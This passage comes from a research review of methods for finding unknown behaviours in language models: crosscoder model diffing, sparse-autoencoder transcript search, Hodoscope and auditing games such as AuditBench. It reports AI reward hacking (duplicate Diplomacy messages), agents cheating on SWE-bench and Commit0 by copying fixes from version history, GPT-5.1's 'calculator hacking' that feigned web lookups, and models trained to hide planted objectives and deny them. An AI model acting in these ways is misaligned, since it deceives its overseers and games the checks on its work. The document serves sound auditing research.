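*H* is the entropy of the groups, a penalty for having many of them. It is 0 for one group, 0.69 for two equal groups and 1.39 for four. Each *D* measures how far the answers lie from the centre of their group, in meaning or in attribution. A higher β produces more groups, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to attribution. The method starts with one group, splits a group when the fall in distance outweighs the rise in *H*, and dissolves groups whose penalty outweighs their reduction in distance.

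Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.5, and splitting the answers into two equal groups would lower D_meaning by 0.1 and D_attribution by 2. The gain is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, which exceeds 0.69, so the method splits them.

Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For comparison, they also clustered the answers by meaning alone, which grouped answers with very different signatures, and by attribution alone, which grouped answers with different meanings. With *H* matched as closely as possible, the joint method had the lowest combined distance in 94% of comparisons.

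That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the attribution distances are much larger than the others and dominate the total. In one setting with equal weights, D_meaning was 0.23 and D_attribution was 13.56, so attribution made up 98% of the total. The comparison also seems unfair to the simpler methods. In one setting, the joint method put nearly all the answers to a question into a single group, and D_attribution was 18.9. Clustering by attribution alone produced several groups, which should bring answers closer to their centres, yet its D_attribution was 45.1. This is probably because the standard clustering method uses means as centres, while the joint method uses medians, which minimise this kind of distance.

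The steering tests are more informative. *Steering* means changing activations while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes. For each group, the researchers took the answer closest to the centre and picked the five or ten features with the largest attributions. They strengthened the group's signature by doubling the features that had favoured the answer and zeroing those that had opposed it, or weakened the signature by doing the reverse. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for answers in that group. The table gives the range over nine settings.

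| Source of the features | Correlation between steering and preference | Change when fully strengthened | Change when fully weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer of a joint group | 0.20 to 0.35 | +0.28 to +0.63 | −2.16 to −0.91 |
| Random answer from a joint group | 0.10 to 0.22 | +0.07 to +0.27 | −1.38 to −0.92 |
| Central answer of a group formed by meaning alone | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.87 to −0.44 | −0.84 to +0.01 |

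When groups were formed by meaning alone, strengthening a group's signature made the model prefer that group's answers less. This is good evidence that answers can have similar meanings without sharing a cause that a few features could control. The joint groups did better, but their correlations were still weak.

An auditor may not learn what they want to know from the groups. When asked who sang a song about God being "one of us", Qwen3-8B named many different artists, including Gloria Gaynor, Dusty Springfield and the Highwaymen. At the coarsest setting, the method found three groups, which differed in style. Answers in the first named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, answers in the second named a band and described it, and answers in the third left the title plain. The artists varied widely within each group, so the grouping reflects how the model formats an answer more than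 where it gets the name. This is unsurprising if attribution counts for so much more than meaning in the grouping.

Cho and colleagues planted no strategies and did not measure recall. They don't report the total computing time, but the main experiment needed attributions for 150,000 answers. They steered only when a question had between two and ten groups, because steering every group would have taken too much computation. A user must also choose the question. The method can then show that a model reaches its answers in several ways, but it doesn't search for questions on which the model behaves oddly.

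### What one model has and another lacks

A developer checking a new model often has an older one that people already know fairly well. Programmers in a similar position read a "diff", a list of the lines that have changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a similar tool for comparing language models, including models with different designs. It searches for features that only one of the two models has.

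The tool is a version of the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models, A and B. Each feature has a single level of activity but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction for B has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to reconstructing B's activations and belongs to A alone.

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same texts through both models and pair up the activations. The models may divide a text into tokens differently, so that one might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the technical paper behind the tool, describes a program that widens the shorter stretch of text until both match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each.

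An ordinary crosscoder is poor at finding differences between two models, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both reduces the training error more than a feature that helps to reconstruct only one. Even the 500 features most specific to one model had some connection to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved about 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 features (about 6,550) for each model and fixed those features' directions for the other model at zero.

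The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta. One feature reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful account when the researchers suppressed this feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying a feature reserved for Llama increased its claims of American superiority, while suppressing that feature had no notable effect. On 30 test questions for each feature, steering changed the answers of the model that had the feature and had almost no effect on the other model's answers.

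A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, revealed a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing the feature made the model try to produce song lyrics it would normally refuse to give, though it mostly made them up. When the feature was amplified, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

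The copyright feature is the best evidence that the tool can find something unexpected. Earlier research had led the team to look for the political features, but they had not known about the copyright difference between the models.

### Thousands of candidates

The main weakness is false positives. The crosscoder reserves the same number of feature slots for each model regardless of how many real differences exist, and training fills most of them. The table shows how the features in the comparison of Qwen and Llama were narrowed from the full reserved lists to the ones the researchers highlighted.

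| Features | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| In use and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as worth a closer look | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted, with clear effects when steered | 4 | 1 |

Most of the flagged features concern general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Features for hacking instructions appeared on both models' lists, so it is doubtful that they reflect a real difference. The researchers suspect that the two models represent some of the same concepts in different ways. A reserved feature therefore shows at most that one model has a particular internal representation, and the other model may still have the concept.

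To check whether a feature was specific to one model, the researchers used a separate method to translate its direction into the other model's activations, then steered both models. A language model rated how differently the two behaved on a scale from 1 to 5. All the highlighted political features scored 5, but a top score is not enough to identify a difference that matters, since a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years also scored 5.

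The flagging step also limits how open the search is. Claude 4.1 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, read a description of each feature and decided whether it was related to anything harmful. Its instructions listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and several other concerns, and a catch-all for anything else worrying. The crosscoder can find features that nobody anticipated, but the model may discard those that don't resemble a familiar risk.

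Jiralerspong and Bricken could measure recall only on artificial data. They generated activations from 2,048 made-up concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, since further tests can rule out a false positive but cannot recover a feature that the search missed.

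For real models, repeated training gives a rough idea of what a single run misses. The team trained the new crosscoder on Qwen and Llama five times, varying the share of reserved features or the random starting point. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. More specific features appeared less often. Those for the political status of Taiwan and of Hong Kong appeared in two runs each, and a feature for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in just one. A developer who trains a single crosscoder is therefore likely to miss some of the narrower differences between models.

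Collecting activations for a pair of models took three H100 graphics cards about a day, and training each crosscoder took one card another day. Describing and checking features required about 500,000 queries to Claude. A company can afford this, but the largest model in the study had 20 billion parameters. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models.

Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor updates. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and a comparison with the previous version might have revealed the change before release. But the tool is still unproven for this, its most obvious use. The technical paper reports that the method can struggle when one model is a further-trained version of the other, and that preliminary experiments of this kind ran into a problem known as "mirror features".

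### Ranking features by benchmark scores

Sparse autoencoders can also reveal slices on which a language model does badly. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, give every feature a score based on how well the model does when the feature is active. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. For each question *i*, let mᵢ be the model's mark, from 0 to 1, and let sᵢ be the feature's total activity divided by the number of tokens. The feature's score is

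Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Suppose a feature for politely declining a request has activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the last one right. The feature scores 0.1/1.0 = 0.1, although the model's accuracy is 33%. A low score suggests that the model has trouble with whatever the feature represents. The method then averages the scores over all benchmarks in which the feature is active.

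Domino and similar methods must find groups of errors and then name them. Grouping by internal computation uses features that already have labels, and a question can belong to several groups to different degrees.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's smaller Gemma2-2B-Instruct, using ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and bias. Both models did poorly on concepts opposed to flattery, such as politely refusing a request or asserting a boundary, and on concepts related to discussions of safety. Other researchers had already reported such weaknesses. Finding them again is a useful check on the method, like SpRAy's recovery of the horse tag, but it doesn't measure recall.

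The same features show which concepts a set of benchmarks leaves out. For Llama, 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten benchmarks, including the assistant explaining why it needs more information. No analysis of the scores could reveal a weakness in these concepts, because the benchmarks contain almost nothing that tests them.

The scores are correlations and involve no intervention. If a feature is active only in a hard mathematics benchmark, it will score low even if the concept it represents causes no difficulty. The formula also sets no minimum number of questions, so a feature active on only one question scores zero if the model answers that question wrongly. A developer could test a low score by writing new questions that involve the concept and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar questions that don't.

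If somebody has already trained an autoencoder for the model, as was the case for both of these, the developer only has to run the benchmarks and record which features are active. But if the questions a model gets wrong have something in common that the autoencoder never learned a feature for, that weakness will not appear in the ranking.

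## Finding patterns in large collections of language-model transcripts

Grouping a model's internal computation requires access to its activations, which companies usually don't share. Transcripts, the records of what people asked a model and what it wrote, are much easier to get. A company that runs a popular model has far more of them than its staff could read. Several methods therefore search only the transcripts. They can show that a model does something odd in certain conversations, but not how the model produces that behavior.

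### A second model as the reader

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, have a second language model read the transcripts. Only this reader model, not the model being studied, needs a sparse autoencoder. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an existing autoencoder of 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which already had labels.

The method describes a whole text with one list of numbers, which records each feature's highest activity at any token. If a feature for apologies has activities of 0, 0, 7 and 2 in a four-token answer, its entry is 7. A single clear apology therefore produces the same entry in a long answer as in a short one, whereas averaging over 1,000 tokens would bring the entry close to zero.

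The method can then compare two collections feature by feature. If the apology feature is active in 300 of model A's 1,000 answers and in 120 of model B's, the difference is 18 percentage points. The method ranks the features by this difference. Because the existing labels are often vague, a language model writes new labels for the top 200 features and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks every answer for each hypothesised property.

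Jiang and colleagues gave ten recent models the same 1,000 chat prompts. They found that Grok-4, from xAI, tries to clarify what the user means unusually often. According to the judge, the share of answers that asked for more context was 46 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for GPT-5, which came second. When a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the "basket", Grok-4 answered for several readings of the question and offered to reassess.

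Finding this large difference didn't require an autoencoder. For comparison, the researchers had a language model describe the differences between answers to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered its descriptions. In the clustered results, Grok-4 tended to close by inviting further questions or clarification, also 46 points more often than GPT-5. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage in token use, which the table gives in millions.

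| Comparison | Autoencoder | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The savings are largest with many models, because the reader processes each answer once, while the language model has to reread the answers for every new comparison.

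Neither the autoencoder nor a language model that read both collections and named the main difference was clearly better at finding a known difference. The researchers compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and ordinary answers with versions rewritten in a particular tone. GPT-5 scored how well the findings matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The autoencoder averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, while the language model averaged 0.90 and 0.78. The autoencoder did better in the harder comparisons among many models, where more of its hypotheses passed the judge's check.

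In the table's third comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered coding problems more methodically both when a system prompt said it was being evaluated and when the prompt said it was deployed in production. The evaluation prompt made answers that began by stating the objective 23 points more common, and the deployment prompt made step-by-step breakdowns 18 points more common. Much of the effect may come from having any such prompt, so the first result, though true, could easily suggest a false explanation if read alone: that the model was more methodical because it was told it was being evaluated.

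Ordinary embeddings, called dense because nearly every entry is non-zero, mostly reflect what a text is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned one in which a model was repeating the same French phrase. When they clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, dense embeddings grouped them by subject, such as time or money. Clustering with only the 500 autoencoder features closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how they were written. These groups were not always easy to tell apart. A judge given only the group descriptions assigned between 55% and 75% of the texts to the correct group, compared with 42% to 98% for the dense embedding.

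### Five hundred findings by chance

A search through tens of thousands of features will find differences even between two batches of answers from the same model. Suppose someone tests 50,000 features at the 1% level, which means that a feature with no real difference has a 1% chance of passing. If there are no real differences, about 500 features will still pass. If there are 100 real differences and the test detects them all, about 600 features will pass, and roughly five in six of those will be false positives. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

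The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature must then pass at a level of 0.01/50,000, or one in five million. This limits the chance of any false finding to at most 1%, but many real but modest differences no longer pass.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, offers a less strict correction for testing about 10,000 autoencoder features at once. The user chooses a number *k*, and the procedure limits the probability of *k* or more false findings. With *k* = 1, a single false finding counts as a failure, as it does under Bonferroni. With *k* = 10, the procedure finds more, but up to nine of the findings may be false without breaking the guarantee. Carlson wrote it for economists who study answers to open-ended survey questions, but it would work equally well on the answers of two language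 models. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead uses knockoffs to try to control the false discovery rate. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features with no connection to the outcome, so the number of copies that look important indicates how many of the original features look important by chance.

Another remedy, which Madras and colleagues also used, is to retest the findings on fresh data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HypotheSAEs. The method trains a small autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict some outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline, and has a language model describe each feature. The researchers generated 20 hypotheses per dataset and tested them on held-out texts. With only 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers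 the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, which a solid finding can easily meet. Across three datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods.

Movva and colleagues also measured how well HypotheSAEs recovers known answers. In one test, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics. HypotheSAEs recovered two exactly. Its versions of the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad. For example, it found roads in New York State instead of roads in the Northeast.

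F1 measures the overlap between the articles that fit a description and those that truly belong to the topic, with 1 for a perfect match. HypotheSAEs averaged an F1 of 0.58, and the best competing method averaged 0.48. On bills from the US Congress, the lead was only 0.67 to 0.65. These tests were also fairly easy, because the topics were the most common ones in the data and the method was given the number of topics to find.

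Jiang and colleagues did not use significance tests. They considered only features whose frequency differed by at least 3 points, and called a hypothesis valid if the judge found a difference of more than 1 point. A 1-point threshold is too low to rule out chance. If each of two models gives 1,000 answers and a property occurs in half of them, a chance difference of 2 points is typical. The judge also reads the same answers that suggested the hypothesis, so this check can detect a wrong label but not a chance difference. The Grok-4 difference is still too large to attribute to chance, since the largest of 50,000 chance differences would be only about 10 points.

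*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. It needs the probabilities that the two models assign to each word of an existing text, but not their activations. It combines these probabilities with an embedding of the word in its context and trains an autoencoder on the result. To discard trivial differences, it keeps a feature only if the two probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Tjuatja and Neubig tested some of their findings on new text.

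The researchers tested BehaviorBox's findings on newly generated text rather than on planted differences. They chose eight strings that appeared in the findings, such as tabs and "https", and predicted which of two models would write each string more often. In 500 new texts from each model, six of the eight predictions held at the 5% level, but only three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The differences are mostly in formatting, but they show that a pattern in how well a model predicts other people's text can also appear in the text it writes.

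### Things that should not go together

Some of the most useful patterns involve two features, such as the cue and the output of a Clever Hans strategy. But an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, so testing them all at the 1% level would produce around 21 million chance findings.

Jiang and colleagues therefore look only for very strong links. They measure the strength of a link between features *i* and *j* with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

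NPMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of texts in which feature *i* is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which both features are. The NPMI is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all 10 Croatian texts contain emojis. If the two features were unrelated, 0.2 texts would have both on average, so they occur together 50 times as often as expected. The NPMI is 3.91/4.61, or about 0.85.

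In their tests with planted links, the researchers kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 whose labels had little in common. The second condition removes pairs with an obvious link, such as "dog" and "pet".

Researchers planted Croatian texts full of emojis, explanations of baseball in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone among thousands of ordinary texts. The autoencoder's candidates included the planted pairings, such as Croatian with emojis, even when only 0.1% of the texts were planted. A language model that read 10,000 texts in ten batches was much less reliable. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. When 0.2% were planted, it missed almost everything.

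This comparison makes the autoencoder look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers found the relevant pairs by searching the candidates for words such as "slavic" and "emoji". Someone who didn't know the answers would have to read the candidates and recognise the strange ones.

They did manage this once with a real model, Tulu-3, an open model that its developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B further on example prompts and responses. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt occurred together with a feature for hope in the response, because many solutions to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct." The language model that searched the same data for comparison missed this.

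The researchers tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five properties, including whether the question was about mathematics, had several parts, or featured a character. Tulu-3 used the sentence most when a mathematics question had several parts and a character, and it sometimes used it for coding questions of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model trained on other data, never used it. The habit is harmless. The evidence for it is about as strong as that for the horse tag, because the researchers changed the cue and saw the output change.

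Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts. They accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, which would explain several disappointing results. The Tulu-3 result supports this view more than the Grok-4 comparison does, since in the Grok-4 case a language model without an autoencoder found much the same thing.

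### Asking a language model what it notices

A simpler approach, called LLM-driven feature discovery, skips the autoencoder and uses a language model to list what is notable in each transcript. Researchers tried this in a short exploratory project on 100,000 chats with Google's Gemini. They split each chat into the user's messages, the model's thoughts and its responses. A language model listed 10 to 20 properties of each piece, such as "uses emojis" or "backtracks in reasoning". The researchers embedded and clustered these descriptions, then had a language model name each cluster based on 100 randomly chosen members. This produced 20,000 features.

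Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, also uses language models to group conversations, mainly to learn what people use the company's models for. The Gemini project focused more on what the model does. It used another language model to rate how interesting each cluster would be to a safety researcher. Some of the most interesting clusters came from the model's thoughts. In different chats, Gemini tracked how many tokens it could still write, got stuck in endless loops, or considered whether a scenario was real or a role-play.

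A language model gives clearer reasons for its labels than an autoencoder does and can describe broader behaviour. But it costs more to run and lists only 20 to 30 properties per chat, while an autoencoder records thousands. Its instructions gave examples of what to look for, including flattery, depression and signs that a model in the chat knows it is being tested. They included a warning not to stick too closely to these examples, but the language model will probably still pick out those behaviours more readily than unlisted ones. Because it was given only one piece of a chat at a time, it also could not detect when a response contradicted the thoughts before it.

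The researchers then tried to predict Gemini's behaviour from the features of the user's messages, and mostly failed. They trained a simple classifier for each of the 1,000 most common features of thoughts and of responses, and scored it by F1 on chats held out from training. A high F1 is hard to reach when a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 100 of 10,000 chats, a classifier that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other chats raises 198 false alarms, and its F1 is only 0.42.

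The classifiers predicted only obvious behaviours well. The best result, an F1 of 0.89, was for mentioning HTTP status codes, the error numbers that web servers send, when the user had asked about programming interfaces. Another was answering in Portuguese when the user wrote in Portuguese. An F1 that high on unseen chats is not a chance finding. The classifiers may have failed on Gemini's stranger behaviour because it depends on details the features don't record, or because it is partly random. The project planted no behaviours, so it provides no discovery rate either.

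### Training runs of the game Diplomacy

Hardly anyone reads the transcripts a model produces during training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched 114 gigabytes of them. They had trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and make alliances that they often break. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes without specifying how to reach them. The model improved in one run but stopped improving in another.

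The researchers searched in two ways for behaviour that became more or less common during training. In the first, they ran the transcripts through Google's Gemma 3 27B with an autoencoder of 262,000 features. They measured each feature's activity in the trained model's own messages and thoughts and calculated how strongly it correlated with the stage of training. Single features were often uninformative, so a language model discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by shared meaning into *meta-features*. In the second, a language model shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and then summarised the games in each batch together. Another language model proposed hypotheses from the 50 batch summaries.

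The search through the summaries found broad changes in strategy, such as more alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy and fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The search through the features found details of wording that the summaries had mostly lost. As training went on, the model, which played France, increasingly posed as Napoleon and gave itself royal titles. It also divided the map into "your area" and "my area", and switched languages mid-conversation.

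Yan and colleagues checked the hypotheses in several ways. Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. A second test gave language-model judges two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and measured how accurately they classified them. A hypothesis passed if giving it to the judges made them significantly more accurate.

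| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Easy to apply, according to experts | Passed the judges' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

Chance can't explain the result for meta-features. The search compared 262,000 features in eight ways each, so it must have found many chance correlations, but only one or two of 29 worthless hypotheses would pass the judges' test at the 5% level.

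A different weakness of the test is that it mainly shows that the description fits the passages. For each hypothesis, the researchers took one passage from places where the behaviour occurred and the other at random. A judge who is told that the Napoleon persona grows more common and sees Napoleon in one passage can easily guess the right answer, even if the persona was just as common at the start.

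Choosing both passages at random hardly changed the average improvement, which was 7 to 8 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but the best meta-features had gained 34 to 53 points in the main test. Short passages also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because a strategy such as proposing a pact while secretly planning an attack rarely fits into 250 tokens.

In a second study, 32 people did the same kind of task and gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Knowing about the division of the map into spheres raised accuracy by 52 points, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 35. But the hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. Of the hypotheses from summaries, only the growing focus on Germany helped. The individual figures are rough because each hypothesis had only about 15 responses.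 Still, like Johnson and colleagues' study of images, the results suggest that a description can seem clear or helpful and still mislead people.

The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and one feature showed that it had learned to send duplicates. This is *reward hacking*, collecting a reward in a way the designers did not intend. While investigating it, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary. A simple text search confirmed both habits. A test for reward hacking would probably have covered the messages but not the diary, because duplicate entries there earned no points.

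The features also distinguished the two training runs before the rewards did. From the sixth batch of games, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game became more active in the successful run but not in the other, while the rewards diverged only at the ninth batch. The result is promising, but it comes from just two runs, and the researchers identified the feature after they knew which run had failed, so it has not yet been tested as a warning sign.

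Finally, they added ten of the meta-features to the instructions of an untrained model, as advice on how to play. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, but its test statistic of 2.91 matches twenty games in each group. With ten, the same averages and spreads give about 2.06, just short of significance at the 5% level. They also didn't test ten other pieces of sensible advice for comparison, so the gain may have little to do with the search.

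### Screening for misbehaviour nobody has named

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and each task leaves a long record. Investigators can search these records with Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, or with Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) points out that both require the investigator to have some behaviour in mind.

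The researchers illustrate the risk with SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known bugs in software. Some agents looked through the project's version history, found the official fix and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such command, it called this "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after reading a report about it.

Hodoscope is a tool that looks for actions that are much more common in one group of transcripts than in others, such as one model's transcripts when several models have taken the same test. A language model first summarises each action without the details of the task, so that searches for a function in two different programs have similar summaries. The tool embeds the summaries and plots them on a two-dimensional map. At each point, it subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of the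 chosen group's actions, and it colours the areas where the chosen group's density is notably higher. A person then clicks on those areas to read the actions.

On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, one region of the map stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been recovering the removed code from the version history, which the test's makers had left in place. Nobody had reported this before. After the makers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. The smaller drops would then be two tasks each and may be partly due to chance.

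Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching a clear case of cheating. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

Anyone who read half a dozen of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 in random order would probably have found the loophole, so it went unnoticed mainly because nobody was reading them. The tool helps more when cheating is rare, as on SWE-bench, where only 2% of the actions of the model in question involved the version history.

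Hodoscope applies no statistical test. It relies on the person reading the actions to dismiss differences that are harmless or due to chance, which is practical when the list is short. A more serious limit is that it finds only behaviour that differs between groups. If every model on a test cheats in the same way and equally often, comparing the models will not reveal the cheating.

OpenAI can also draw on its users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models, which think at length before answering, can use people's responses in real conversations to detect that a model has done something wrong and identify what it was. This method doesn't need a list of misbehaviours, but it seems best suited to failures that users notice, since someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

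*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, describes a way to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour before anyone has used a new model. The model writes new replies in conversations that people had with an earlier one, and auditors examine them. OpenAI also used the replies to estimate how common each kind of misbehaviour would be after release, and found the estimates informative when it tested them on four models of the GPT-5 series. The hardest part is simulating tools realistically, since a new model may run a search that the old one never did.

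One such search found a new behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", according to a company text quoted by the forum user Jayjader. A training error had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tools, so the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The evaluation used only conversations with GPT-5, yet it revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released. Calculator hacking later accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour.

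Researchers outside OpenAI do not have access to its private conversations. To test whether public ones could substitute for them, OpenAI had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a collection that users had agreed to share. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour that it already tracks. The results can show whether old public chats reproduce these known failures at realistic rates. They can't show whether the chats would have revealed calculator hacking, because the categories were fixed in advance.

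## Auditing agents tested on language models with planted behaviours

OpenAI's search of simulated replies found calculator hacking, but it could not measure a discovery rate, because that requires planted flaws. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a flaw by training a language model to have a hidden behaviour. An investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is then studies the model on a limited budget, and wins by describing it correctly.

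### A hidden objective and four human teams

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 and reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The subject model had learned to aim for high scores from its reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the researchers planted the behaviour. They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide the reason. A replica that Sheshadri and colleagues made from Llama 3.3 70B also exploited five flaws left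 out of this later training, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on.

To succeed, an investigator has to find the one strategy behind dozens of seemingly unrelated quirks, and reporting only that the model puts chocolate in odd recipes is not enough. Someone searching an ordinary model would have a similar goal.

Three of the four human teams succeeded. This is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate the discovery rate well, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. The game also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show whether the teams would wrongly report one.

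### Replacing the teams with agents

Researchers can run an agent from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator agent played the same game using chat, training-data search, and interpretability tools. It won 13% of single runs. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis, as MAIA had done with images. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent pool their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

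Much of that gain could come from having more attempts. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, four independent runs include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). A larger pool would contain the right answer more often, so the pooling agent, which succeeded 42% of the time, probably passed over some correct findings. The researchers also caution that they developed and tested the agent on the same game.

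A second agent searched more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel to provoke worrying behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but someone still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A reader of the post objected that the three it missed included two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and cheating on programming tests.

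A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other two results come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't measure how often the agents would wrongly report one in an unmodified model.

### AuditBench

One game with one model can't show which tools help in general. *AuditBench* has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when the conversation turns to foreign policy.

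The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model on either 3,000 example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time when given prompts designed to extract a confession, and those trained on conversations confessed about 9% of the time. The researchers therefore trained every model to stop confessing, using either a milder method that trained it on examples of good denials or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

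The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The most useful additions exploited the fact that the models had learned to keep their secret mainly when answering as an assistant:

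- In *text completion*, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format.
- In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to carry on from there.

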